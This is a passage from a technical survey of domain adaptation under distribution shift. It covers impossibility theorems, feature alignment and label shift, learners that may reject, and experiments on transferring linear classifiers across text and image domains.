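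### Two impossibility theorems

Example 8 could be dismissed for violating covariate shift, so Ben-David and colleagues modify it to satisfy that assumption. Between 0.9 and 1, the source now produces only the odd-numbered points of a fine grid, and the target only the even-numbered points. No input occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are.

The paper's Theorem 1 shows that covariate shift and a small λ do not together guarantee a low target error. For every ε > 0, there are a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs with the following property. For every learning algorithm and every sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and has λ ≤ ε, yet the algorithm's target error is at least 50% with probability at least 50%. The theorem covers both thresholds and linear classifiers with many features.

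The proof compares two labellings of the target, one with all 1s and one with all 0s:

1. λ is small under both, as in the table. (A smaller ε makes it as small as desired.)
2. The learner's data are the same under both, so its choice of classifier cannot depend on which one is true.
3. Any answer to a target input is right under exactly one of the two labellings. The classifier's two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

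If a coin toss decides between the labellings, every algorithm has an expected target error of exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

Even λ = 0 would not guarantee that a classifier that fits the source also fits the target. Suppose that all source inputs lie below 0.5 and have label 1, while all target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. A classifier that predicts 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it fits the source perfectly with a cut-off of either 0.5 or 1. The cut-off at 0.5 is also perfect on the target if the target labels are all 0, and the cut-off at 1 is if they are all 1. λ is 0 in both cases, but the source data cannot show which cut-off to choose. Similarly, the book reviews cannot show how to weight the phrase "a breeze", which never appears in them.

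Theorem 2 states that covariate shift plus a small divergence is not enough either. Suppose the source is the 500 points 0.001, 0.003, …, 0.999, all with label 0, and the target is the 500 points 0, 0.002, …, 0.998. Any interval contains almost the same share of each domain, so half the divergence, as measured by thresholds, is only 0.2%. If the target labels are all 0, λ is 0. If they are all 1, λ is 99.8%, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on nearly every target input. The learner again receives the same data in both cases.

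The earlier bound gives a guarantee when the divergence and λ are both small. Assuming covariate shift does not strengthen it, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting".

That conclusion holds only when the source may omit the target's inputs or make them extremely rare. If every kind of target input is reasonably common in the source, the covariate shift assumption is very useful because it lets importance weighting work. Formal overlap, which requires only that target inputs have nonzero source probability, is a much weaker condition. Ben-David and colleagues point out that their examples would show the same thing if each missing point had a tiny source probability. If the target's points had a combined source probability of one in a million, a learner with 10,000 source examples would have a 1% chance of seeing any.

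### Aligning features can destroy the shared classifier

A developer can measure the source error and the divergence, but not λ, so an obvious strategy is to learn a representation that makes the first two small. The best-known method is the *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016. One network computes features, and a second predicts from them whether an input came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the first network to make the second less accurate, while also training a classifier to predict the source labels from the same features. If the second network can do no better than chance, the two domains look alike in those features.

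The trouble is that λ also depends on the representation. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single number x as input:

- Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2.
- Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2.

The rule "answer 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect on both domains, so λ is 0. This rule is a linear classifier on the features x and x², because it answers 1 when x² − x is less than 3/4. Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But the label is now 1 above 1/2 for source inputs and below 1/2 for target inputs. Any classifier on this representation is right on one domain exactly where it is wrong on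 the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and λ rises from 0 to 1. Reducing the source error from 10% to 5% therefore raises the target error from 90% to 95%.

Alignment would have worked if the representation had mapped each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1. The two domains would again be identical, but the target labels would be 1 above 1/2, like the source labels, and λ would stay at 0. Unlabelled data gives no basis for choosing between the two maps, since both align the domains perfectly and allow zero source error.

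Zhao and colleagues also propose an upper bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling functions. This difference is zero under covariate shift, so they infer that low source error and matching inputs are then enough to guarantee low target error. The 1,000 alternating points are a counterexample: the source error is zero, the divergence is negligible and one labelling function covers both domains, but the target error can be 100%. Their proof works only if the labelling function belongs to the family of classifiers that defines the divergence, and the alternating function doesn't because it isn't a threshold.

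### Unequal class proportions

Alignment always causes errors when the class proportions differ. Suppose half of the source reviews are unfavourable but only a tenth of the target reviews are. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of reviews unfavourable in both. A classifier with no source errors labels half of them unfavourable, so at least 40% of its labels on the target are wrong. More generally, the source and target error rates of any classifier that uses these features must add up to at least 40%.

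Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. Let D_Y be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class proportions of the two domains and D_Z the same quantity for the features. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If D_Y is at least D_Z, then

source error + target error ≥ ½(√D_Y − √D_Z)².

For the reviews, D_Y is about 0.147, so with perfect alignment the two errors must total at least 7.3%. This is far below the 40% from the direct argument, and the paper acknowledges that the bound is not always tight. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes.

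Zhao and colleagues' experiments on three datasets of handwritten and street-number digits matched the theory's prediction. In all four pairs of domains they plotted, DANN's target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while its source accuracy kept rising.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested a remedy that reweights the source classes to match the target's proportions before aligning the features. This requires an estimate of the target proportions. Suppose a classifier recognises each of two equally common source classes 90% of the time, and assigns 18% of target inputs to the first class. If the features within each class have the same distribution in both domains, the first class's true share p of the target satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18, so p is 10%. For more classes, the method solves the same kind of equation using the classifier's full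 confusion matrix.

The table shows their results on VisDA, a benchmark for transfer from synthetic to real images. For the right-hand column, they kept only 30% of the source images in half of the classes.

| Target accuracy | Original source | Unbalanced source |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.4% | 49.0% |
| Feature alignment (DANN) | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| Alignment with estimated class weights | 63.5% | 60.2% |

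Making the source unbalanced cut the benefit of alignment from 13.5 percentage points to less than 4, and the class weights restored most of it. On an unbalanced digit task, using the true class weights in the alignment step alone raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, which is good evidence that mismatched proportions caused the loss. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best point in each training run, chosen using target test labels that a developer would not have.

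Class weights don't help in the example with the shifted intervals, because both classes make up half of each domain, so the estimated weights are all 1 and λ stays at 1. Class weighting assumes *generalized label shift*, meaning that the features within each class have the same distribution in both domains. Checking this assumption requires target labels.

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, identify what a representation needs in an idealised setting with unlimited source data. They assume that the best prediction for any given input is the same in every domain, and that each domain contains inputs for every possible best prediction. Under these assumptions, training on any one domain is guaranteed to give the best possible classifier for all of them if and only if the representation meets two requirements. First, a single predictor using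 the representation must be able to do as well on every domain as the best predictor using the raw inputs. Second, every domain must produce the same set of feature vectors, but the frequencies can differ. Unequal class proportions are therefore no obstacle in principle. In the interval example, both maps meet the second requirement, but only x → 2 − x meets the first.

They also prove that a developer who knows nothing about the target cannot expect to learn such a representation. For every target outside the source's support on which the learned representation beats a constant one (which maps all inputs to the same vector), it does worse than the constant one on many other targets.

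### Allowing the learner to refuse

All of these learners must produce a classifier, however strange the target looks. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner refuse instead. It receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, then either outputs a classifier or rejects. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

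- *Soundness*: if the learner outputs a classifier, its target error is at most a constant times λ, plus a small margin ε.
- *Completeness*: if source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner does not reject.

Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the first by always rejecting.

A developer could in principle compute the divergence and reject when it is large. But according to Klivans and colleagues, all known algorithms for this take exponential time even for linear classifiers, which theorists call *halfspaces*. Their own algorithm for linear classifiers without a threshold avoids the computation. It assumes that the source inputs follow a known distribution of a well-behaved kind, such as a standard normal distribution, and assumes nothing about the target:

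1. Fit a weight vector to the source labels.
2. Bound its angle to the weight vector of the best shared classifier. For such source inputs, the share on which two of these classifiers disagree is proportional to the angle between their weight vectors. If both have low source error, the angle must be small.
3. Check on the unlabelled target inputs that no classifier within this angle disagrees with the fitted one too often. If one might, reject.

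For example, with two features, two classifiers whose boundaries differ by an angle of 2 degrees disagree on about 1.1% of normally distributed inputs. If 30% of the target inputs fell in the wedge between the boundaries, the fitted classifier could be wrong on all of them, so the learner should reject. If the target inputs are spread out more evenly, the uncertainty about the boundary matters little. The learner's running time is polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε.

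Linear classifiers with a threshold are harder because nearly all source labels may be the same, which leaves little information about the boundary's direction. A different algorithm handles this case in time d^O(log 1/ε) when the d features have a standard normal distribution and some linear classifier is perfect on both domains. It looks for enough examples of both labels to locate the boundary precisely. If it finds only one label, it checks that the target inputs are concentrated enough for that label to remain correct for almost all of them.

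The option to reject largely removes the problem behind Theorem 1, because the learner can detect when the target inputs lie where the source has none. It doesn't remove the problem behind Theorem 2, where the inputs look alike and only the labels differ. Klivans and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which the inputs have the same distribution in both domains and the target labels are either the same as the source labels or all swapped. Completeness forbids the learner to reject in this case. If the labels are the same, λ is 0 and the learner must output a nearly perfect classifier. If they are swapped, λ is 1 and that same classifier is wrong on nearly every target input. So no learner of this kind can guarantee an error much below λ.

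The constant in front of λ also matters. A more general theorem in the paper, which covers linear classifiers with a threshold as well as richer families, guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε. If λ is 3%, this bound allows an error of 96%.

### A bound without the source error

Later work lowered the error guarantee to λ plus the lowest source error in the family plus ε. Since λ already includes a source error, this counts source mistakes twice. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the extra source-error term.

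The new quantity, *shift multiaccuracy error*, compares a classifier h with every classifier f in the family:

SMAE(h) = the largest value, over all f, of [share of target inputs on which h and f disagree − source error of f].

Computing this requires source labels and target inputs but no target labels. The link to the target error takes two steps. Let f* be the classifier that achieves the joint error λ. As in the proof of the earlier bound, the target error of h is at most the target error of f* plus the share of target inputs on which h and f* disagree. By definition, that share is at most the source error of f* plus SMAE(h). The two errors of f* add up to λ, and therefore

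target error of h ≤ λ + SMAE(h).

An algorithm from fairness research can train h so that SMAE(h) is at most a small margin plus a version of the divergence. This bound no longer has a separate term for the lowest source error.

In the earlier example, where source and target are identical and annotators mislabel a random 20% of examples, this lowers the bound from 60% to 40% for a suitably trained h.

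But in this example, h is less accurate on source data than the classifier found by ordinary training. To make SMAE(h) zero, h must disagree with the true rule on exactly 20% of inputs, for example by giving the opposite answer at random one time in five. If it disagreed less often, its disagreement with the reversed rule, which is also a linear classifier, would exceed that rule's source error of 80%. The annotators' mistakes are independent of these deviations, so the error of h is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, compared with 20% for the best source classifier. Using h lowers accuracy on unchanged data but limits the damage if the target labels turn out to be reversed, so which classifier is preferable depends on how seriously a developer takes that possibility.

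The stronger guarantee also takes more computation. Stavropoulos proves that, for linear classifiers and normally distributed source inputs, any algorithm in the *statistical query* model needs at least d^Ω(1/ε) time. This model covers algorithms that use only averages over the data, including gradient descent in its usual form. Up to constants in the exponent, halving ε squares this minimum time. The earlier algorithm of Klivans and colleagues for linear classifiers without a threshold runs in polynomial time because its guarantee allows a larger multiple of λ.

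### Why λ is unobservable

λ remains in every one of these guarantees, and Stavropoulos notes that in general nobody can estimate it without target labels. Suppose the best linear classifier has a source error of 5% and the target inputs have exactly the same distribution as the source inputs. If the target labels follow that classifier, λ is 5%. If they are the reverse of the source labels, every classifier's source and target errors add up to 100%, so λ is 100%. Reversing the labels on only part of the inputs gives values in between. The source labels therefore provide a lower limit for λ, namely the lowest source error, and nothing more.

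More unlabelled data do not narrow this range. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that may answer with a set of labels rather than one. If source and target may differ in any way, additional target inputs give a better estimate of the input distribution but do not show how the labels arise. A system can still avoid leaving out the correct label by including every label that might be right, but a set of all the labels is useless.

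A developer who assumes covariate shift with good overlap can estimate any classifier's target error by reweighting its source mistakes, and can compute λ from these estimates. In Example 7 this gives the correct value of 20%. Example 8 has the same data, so the estimate is again 20%, but the true value is 10%, and the classifier that achieves the estimated 20% is wrong on every target input.

Trying to reduce the divergence can raise λ even when no network is learning new features. Stavropoulos warns that reweighting the source to resemble the target may increase λ arbitrarily. In Example 8, reweighting reduces the divergence to zero, but the reweighted source contains only 1s where the target contains only 0s, so λ rises from 10% to 100%.

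A few target labels make it possible to estimate an upper limit on λ. Any single classifier's source error plus its target error is such a limit, and a modest labelled sample is enough to estimate both errors.

### How far the worst cases bear on ordinary data

An impossibility theorem shows that every algorithm fails in some case, but not how often such cases occur. Klivans and colleagues call their example with swapped labels "contrived". The alternating points are just as artificial, since few real labels alternate between neighbouring inputs. We can therefore infer little about typical datasets from Theorem 2, although a change in what the labels mean can have the same effect as a swap.

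The situation behind Theorem 1 is more common and arises, for instance, whenever new products bring new phrases into reviews. Unequal class proportions are also common, so the lower bound for feature alignment probably matters more in practice than either general theorem.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study how well the best possible learner does under covariate shift on average, rather than in the worst case. They assume that the source, target and true classifier are drawn from a known probability distribution. The best possible learner weights each classifier consistent with its data by that classifier's probability, then gives each target input the most probable label.

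In one of their examples, inputs lie on a circle and the true classifier is a line through the centre, with every direction equally likely. The source covers one quarter of the circle, and the target covers a different quarter that does not overlap with it. If the target is the opposite quarter, the best learner makes no errors, because a line through the centre always gives opposite points opposite labels. If the target is a neighbouring quarter, the best learner's average error is 12.5%, even though this target is closer to the source.

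In another example, the divergence is as large as possible, so the bound based on it permits any target error, yet the best average error is zero. The source is a vertical line segment centred on the origin, and the target is a parallel segment one unit to the right, centred at an unknown height c. The learner knows in advance that the true boundary is the straight line through both centres. It can therefore work out c and the boundary from the unlabelled target inputs, and it needs only one labelled source example to tell which class is on which side.

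In this example, the learner's prior knowledge supplies the link that the impossibility theorems show is necessary. If the boundary actually crosses the target segment near one end, the learner mislabels almost half of the target and cannot detect the error, because the unlabelled data look exactly the same. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify such knowledge precisely.

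An average over plausible cases is also a poor guide when someone chooses the target inputs to cause errors. Spammers look for wordings that a filter misclassifies, and people trying to evade a monitor on an AI system can do the same, so the cases they produce may be much closer to the worst case than to the average.

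## Experiments on text and images that search for a shared classifier

With labels from both domains, researchers can measure whether an ordinary dataset has a good shared classifier and whether source training finds it.

### Product reviews and newspaper text

Blitzer and colleagues ran such a test in 2011 to check their assumption that one linear predictor is good on both domains. One task was to predict the star rating of a review. The other was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 37 other categories. The tagger computes linear scores from about 200,000 features of a word and its neighbours. Its two domains were Wall Street Journal articles and abstracts of biomedical papers.

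| Test data | Trained on this domain only | Pooled with the other domain |
|---|---|---|
| Book reviews (other domain: kitchen appliances) | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Wall Street Journal (other domain: biomedical abstracts) | 3.7% | 4.2% |

Using one predictor for both domains raised the squared error in predicted star ratings for book reviews by about 2% and the share of newspaper words tagged wrongly by about 14%, both in relative terms. Other pairs of product categories gave similar results, and Blitzer and colleagues concluded that one good predictor exists for both domains.

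The source-only errors appear only in bar charts, but the scales give a rough idea of their size. For taggers trained on biomedical abstracts and tested on the newspaper, the scale goes up to 30%, about seven times the pooled tagger's error. For book reviews, the scale ends at 1.9, so the source-only error is at most about 0.5 above the pooled error. The lack of target labels therefore probably reduced accuracy more than sharing a classifier did, especially in tagging. Some of the tagging gap comes from a shortage of training data, because only about 25,000 words of biomedical text had labels, compared with a million words of the newspaper.

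The coupled algorithm closes part of the gap without target labels by using unlabelled text to link new phrases to familiar ones. It consistently beat source-only training in the eight pairings of product categories that share little vocabulary. After training on ratings of kitchen appliances, it treated "illustrations" and "good reference" as positive signs in a book review and "trite" as a negative one. Importance weighting did not consistently improve results on the reviews.

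The pooled test gives exact figures for only two pairs of domains, and for each pair it gives only the average error on one domain. If the whole increase of 0.03 for books came from 3% of the reviews, the average squared error on those reviews would have risen by 1.0.

Still, the small increase in error shows that not many common phrases reverse their meaning between domains. A pooled linear predictor can use words that reveal the domain, such as "dishwasher", to add a constant to the rating of every kitchen review. But it cannot give "very predictable" a negative weight for novels and a positive one for ovens, so many such reversals would have made the pooled error much higher.

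### A better classifier on the same image features

Word counts are a fixed representation, while a neural network learns its own. A network that fails on a new domain may therefore have learned the wrong features, or its last layer, which is a linear classifier, may be making poor use of good ones. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They used DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each show the same classes in several domains, such as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. One domain serves as the target, and the others together form the source. The experiment had four steps:

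1. Take ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and fine-tune it on the source domains.
2. Freeze the network and remove its last layer.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to the frozen features, using labelled images from both the source and the target.
4. Test this pooled classifier on other images from the target.

The pooled classifier was roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best methods of the time, which used only source labels. It usually came close to a whole network trained on all the domains, though it fell about 5 points short on a few of them. Features that had never been adjusted to the target therefore supported a far better linear classifier than the one learned in source training.

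The pooled classifier may have performed well because the network has so many features that a linear classifier could fit almost anything. To check this, Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the experiment with features from ImageNet training alone. The pooled classifier no longer performed reliably well, so fine-tuning on the source domains must have made the target classes easier to separate too.

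The experiment provides little evidence about the excess error from sharing a classifier, because the whole network used for comparison also had to work on every domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues also infer that a small amount of target data is enough to retrain the last layer, but they did not test small amounts. They used the benchmark's default split, which makes 80% of each domain available for training.

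### Whitening each domain separately

Rosenfeld and colleagues then looked for a better classifier without using target labels. They start from the idea that each domain distorts a common set of underlying features in its own way. If so, undoing the distortions should allow one linear classifier to work everywhere. Their tool is *whitening*. For a domain d with mean μ_d and covariance matrix Σ_d, it replaces the features x with

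z = Σ_d^(−1/2) · (x − μ_d).

Afterwards, every feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in that domain, and no two features are correlated.

For example, suppose there are two independent underlying features, each with a standard normal distribution, and the label is 1 when their sum is positive. Photos show both features unchanged, while sketches double the first and halve the second. The best weights are (1, 1) for photos and (½, 2) for sketches. Each pair is perfect on its own domain but wrong on 17% of the other, and no single linear classifier has error rates on the two domains that add up to less than 17%. Whitening leaves the photos unchanged but halves the first feature and doubles the second in sketches, so the weights (1, 1) become perfect on both domains.

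Whitening cannot undo every distortion. If sketches reversed the sign of both features, their covariance matrix would match that of the photos, and the classifier would be wrong on every sketch. The paper's theory excludes such cases by assuming that a domain's covariance is enough to identify its distortion.

The full method, *domain-adjusted regression* (DARE), whitens each source domain with its own covariance matrix and fits one linear classifier to all of them. The target's covariance is unknown, so DARE uses the average of the source domains' whitening matrices. This average was close to the right matrix for most targets but noticeably off for the sketches in PACS, one of the datasets. The target's mean is also unknown, so DARE requires the classifier to give every class the same probability at the mean of each source domain, in the hope that the mean of a new domain will not affect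 the predictions either.

The table averages the paper's results over the domains of three datasets. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors that best fit different domains, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Accuracy is measured for linear classifiers trained on the same frozen features with source labels only.

| Dataset | Similarity, raw features | Similarity, whitened | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DARE |
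|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.63 | 0.69 | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.90 | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 0.27 | 0.65 | 77.9% | 77.7% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the low similarity on raw features explains why a single linear classifier usually does poorly on all domains at once. This seems to conflict with their first experiment, where a single linear classifier on raw features did nearly as well as a whole network. The likely explanation is that weight vectors can differ greatly and still give the same predictions. If two features are nearly copies of each other, one classifier may rely only on the first and another only on the second. Their weight vectors are then perpendicular, but they agree on almost every input. The VLCS results support this explanation, since whitening more than doubled the similarity there without improving accuracy.

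A good shared classifier can exist in raw feature space even though no domain's own best classifier is close to it. Whitening recovers only a small part of the 10 to 15 points of accuracy gained by using target labels. On DomainNet, the largest of the datasets, DARE raised average accuracy from 40.1% to 42.4%, but ordinary training with more weight on small source domains reached 41.9%. Replacing the averaged matrix with one estimated from unlabelled target images did not make DARE better than existing adaptation methods. The authors suspect there were too few images to estimate such large matrices.

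### Retraining the last layer against spurious features

A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. The standard example is the background in Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Networks trained on this dataset tend to misclassify waterbirds on land. The usual measure of success is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and spurious feature.

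Kirichenko, Izmailov and colleagues found that replacing only the last layer can fix much of the problem. Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, freezes the trained network and fits a new linear classifier to held-out images, with equal numbers from each of the four combinations of bird and background. The background does not predict the bird in this balanced set, so the new classifier has to rely on other features. The network had already learned those features, but its original last layer gave too much weight to the background.

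Later work found some improvement even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself was helping. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on two image and two text datasets in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found that the balance of the held-out data explained the results. Retraining did not help when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set, and helped a great deal when the mix was more even. The measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that networks bias the last layer by compressing training examples of the same class into nearly identical features, and that fresh examples remove this bias. Some variants of retraining balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong.

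The benefit therefore comes from the labels of the rare groups rather than from the retraining step. The problem is also easier than in DomainBed because waterbirds on land are rare in the source but not absent. The source labels contain the necessary information, and only the proportions are wrong. A developer who doesn't know which feature is spurious cannot balance the groups directly.

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain part of the original mistake and offer a remedy that needs no group labels. Standard training of a linear classifier penalizes the square of each weight. A spurious feature with five times the scale of the reliable one needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so its penalty is 25 times smaller. Whitening removes this advantage by giving every direction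 the same variance. Unlike DARE, it treats all training data as a single domain.

They demonstrate this on simulated data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in testing. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the spurious feature. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect in every group as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples. When there are more noise features than examples, they prove a formula for the values the weights approach in large samples. Under the simulation's settings, the formula implies that the spurious feature contributes only about 2% as much to the score as the reliable one. They report that whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks.

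This remedy relies on the spurious feature having the larger variance. If the reliable feature varied more, ordinary training would already favour it, and whitening would remove a useful bias.

### How many target labels are enough

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) ran a test with smaller amounts of target data in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their method, DiWA, fine-tunes a network many times with different settings and averages the resulting weights. In one experiment on Office-Home, the source was clip art, product pictures and photos, and the target was the "Art" domain. They froze three networks and retrained the last layer, which is the classifier, on target images only.

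| Frozen features | No target labels | 20% of the target | 80% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training only | – | 61.2% | 74.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the source | 62.9% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| DiWA (average of 20 fine-tuned networks) | 67.3% | 70.4% | 78.1% |

The Art domain has about 2,400 images in 65 classes, so 20% of it is seven or eight images per class. Using 20% of the domain raised the fine-tuned network's accuracy by 5 points, and using 80% raised it by 12, so the claim that a small amount of target data gives excellent performance is only partly right here. A pooled classifier might have done better at 20%, because it could also have used the source images.

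With 80% of the target labels, fine-tuning on the source made almost no difference, whereas ImageNet features failed in the experiment of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Their classifier had to fit all the domains at once, while this one had to fit only Art, which may explain the different results. ImageNet features may separate the classes well within each domain but require different weights in each. If so, fine-tuning would mainly help by making a shared classifier possible. This explanation is only plausible, because the two experiments also differ in other ways.

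### When the features are missing

A new last layer can only use information that the frozen features contain. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove that a simplified two-layer network under ordinary training learns reliable and spurious features at the same time, but learns the spurious ones faster if they correlate more strongly with the label. If training stops early, the network may barely have learned the reliable features.

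One experiment used ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two classes. In the main version, shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one source domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the target. A classifier based on shape is therefore fairly accurate in all three domains, while one based on colour does far worse than guessing on the target.

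On frozen features from ordinary training, an ordinary last layer reached 12% accuracy on the target domain. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which looks for a single classifier that is optimal in every source domain, reached 60% on the same features, and the best of several related methods reached 68%. Chen and colleagues then trained the network in rounds, each concentrating on examples that the previous rounds got wrong. IRM reached 71% on the resulting features, close to the 72% of the reference they call an oracle. Most of the original shortfall therefore came from the choice of classifier, and a smaller part from poorly learned features.

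Finding the better classifier may still depend on using target labels to choose among training runs. Ramé and colleagues trained whole networks on ColoredMNIST. IRM reached 59% target accuracy when they chose among runs using target labels, but only 10% when they chose by accuracy on source data. DiWA reached about 10% either way, because averaging networks that all rely on colour produces another network that relies on colour.

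Chen and colleagues also retrained last layers on datasets from WILDS, a collection of natural distribution shifts. The measures differ between datasets, but higher scores are always better.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue from different hospitals, accuracy | 74.3 | 95.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 55.5 | 77.3 |
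| FMoW: land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 33.6 | 42.0 |
| Amazon: star ratings, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 51.1 | 48.0 |
| iWildCam: animals in camera-trap photos, macro F1 | 28.2 | 23.2 |

For Camelyon17, the new layer was trained on a random mix of source and target images, so the 21-point gain shows that a good pooled classifier existed. For the other datasets, it was trained on a separate validation set whose distribution differed from the source. The losses on Amazon and iWildCam do not prove that the features were inadequate, because the validation set may have been too small or too different from the target. On FMoW, even the new layer was wrong on most images in the worst region. Richer features from training in rounds raised its accuracy only to 43.5%, a gain within the margin of error. Missing features are therefore less clearly to blame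 on these datasets than on ColoredMNIST.

### Separate weights for each domain

If the domains need different classifiers, a developer with some target labels can give each domain its own weights. To see the trade-off, suppose there is a single feature whose correct weight differs by 0.1 between the domains. The feature and the label noise both have variance 1, and the source has practically unlimited labels. A pooled fit then uses the source weight, while a separate fit uses only the target labels. A partially shared fit starts from the source weight and moves towards the target estimate, here by the best possible fraction of the distance.

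| Labelled target examples | Extra squared error, shared weight | Separate weight | Partially shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |

Pooling labels from both domains helps when target labels are few, because the noise in a classifier trained on the target alone then causes more error than the difference between the domains does. This advantage reverses as target labels become plentiful. The tagging experiments of Blitzer and colleagues fit this pattern. On biomedical text, with 25,000 labelled words, their coupled tagger trained on labels from both domains beat a tagger trained on the biomedical labels alone. On the newspaper text, with a million labelled words, pooling raised the error.

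In *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2007), Hal Daumé III let domains share part of a linear classifier by duplicating each example's features. One copy goes in a block that both domains use, and the other goes in a block reserved for the example's own domain. An ordinary linear classifier trained on this longer vector learns common weights plus a correction for each domain, so "very predictable" can count as negative in a review of a novel and positive in a review of an oven.

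Wang, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Cross Domain Adaptation by Learning Partially Shared Classifiers*, write the same idea as

source score = w·Θx + u·x,  target score = w·Θx + v·x.

Here Θ maps the features to a smaller set that both domains share, w holds the shared weights, and u and v are the corrections. Training adds a penalty proportional to ‖u‖² + ‖v‖². A very large penalty forces both corrections to zero and leaves a single shared classifier, while a very small penalty allows two nearly independent classifiers. The right penalty depends on how much the domains differ, and estimating that difference requires target labels.

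Mingsheng Long and colleagues introduced residual transfer networks in 2016 to learn the correction without target labels. The method assumes that the source and target classifiers differ by a small function, and it fits that function partly by making the network's predictions on unlabelled target inputs more confident. This can help when the classes form clear clusters. But a classifier can be just as confident with the labels reversed, so the impossibility results still apply.

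Weights may also need to differ within a class. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that a linear classifier implicitly treats each class as a single cluster, because it has only one weight vector per class. For example, if a feature is around 2 for photos of dogs, around −2 for sketches of dogs and around 0 for all cats, no threshold on it separates dogs from cats. Adding the square of the feature as a second feature would separate them without separate weights for photos and sketches.

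### Newer pretrained models

The pooled experiments above used ResNet-50 and older text features. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test transfer with newer models but train their classifiers only on source labels.

The most favourable result comes from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), which uses DINOv3, a large image network trained without labels. The experiment trains linear probes to predict properties of artificial scenes, such as an animal's position, in one visual style and tests them in another. It subtracts each style's average features first, so it tests only whether the directions transfer. In the new style, the predictions correlated at 0.65 with the true values, compared with 0.23 for a network with random weights. For animal positions, the correlation was about 0.76. One set of directions works fairly well for both styles, but less well than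 within a single style.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) reports less encouraging results for networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue and used to recognise dividing cells. On new domains, linear probes had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.66. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Fine-tuning the networks with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights, nearly closed the gap between familiar and new domains for some of them. The source labels therefore contained enough information for good transfer, but a probe on the frozen features did not capture it. Training a second probe on labels from both domains would show whether those features support a good shared classifier.

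The results on DomainBed are mixed as well. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports results for a frozen network without target labels. On PACS, ordinary training reached 93% accuracy on photos but 38% on sketches. IRM had the same average accuracy as ordinary training on PACS and differed by less than half a point on two other datasets. Rosenfeld and colleagues had found small gains from IRM on frozen features but attributed them mainly to how it balances the source domains.

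Transfer probably depends on whether the network processes the two domains in similar ways. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varies the domains in the training data of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. CLIP generalized better when its training data included more diverse domains, and it did worse on domains whose images had little in common with the others. When it generalized well to new combinations of class and domain, it also shared more internal features between domains.

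## Experiments with linear probes on language models

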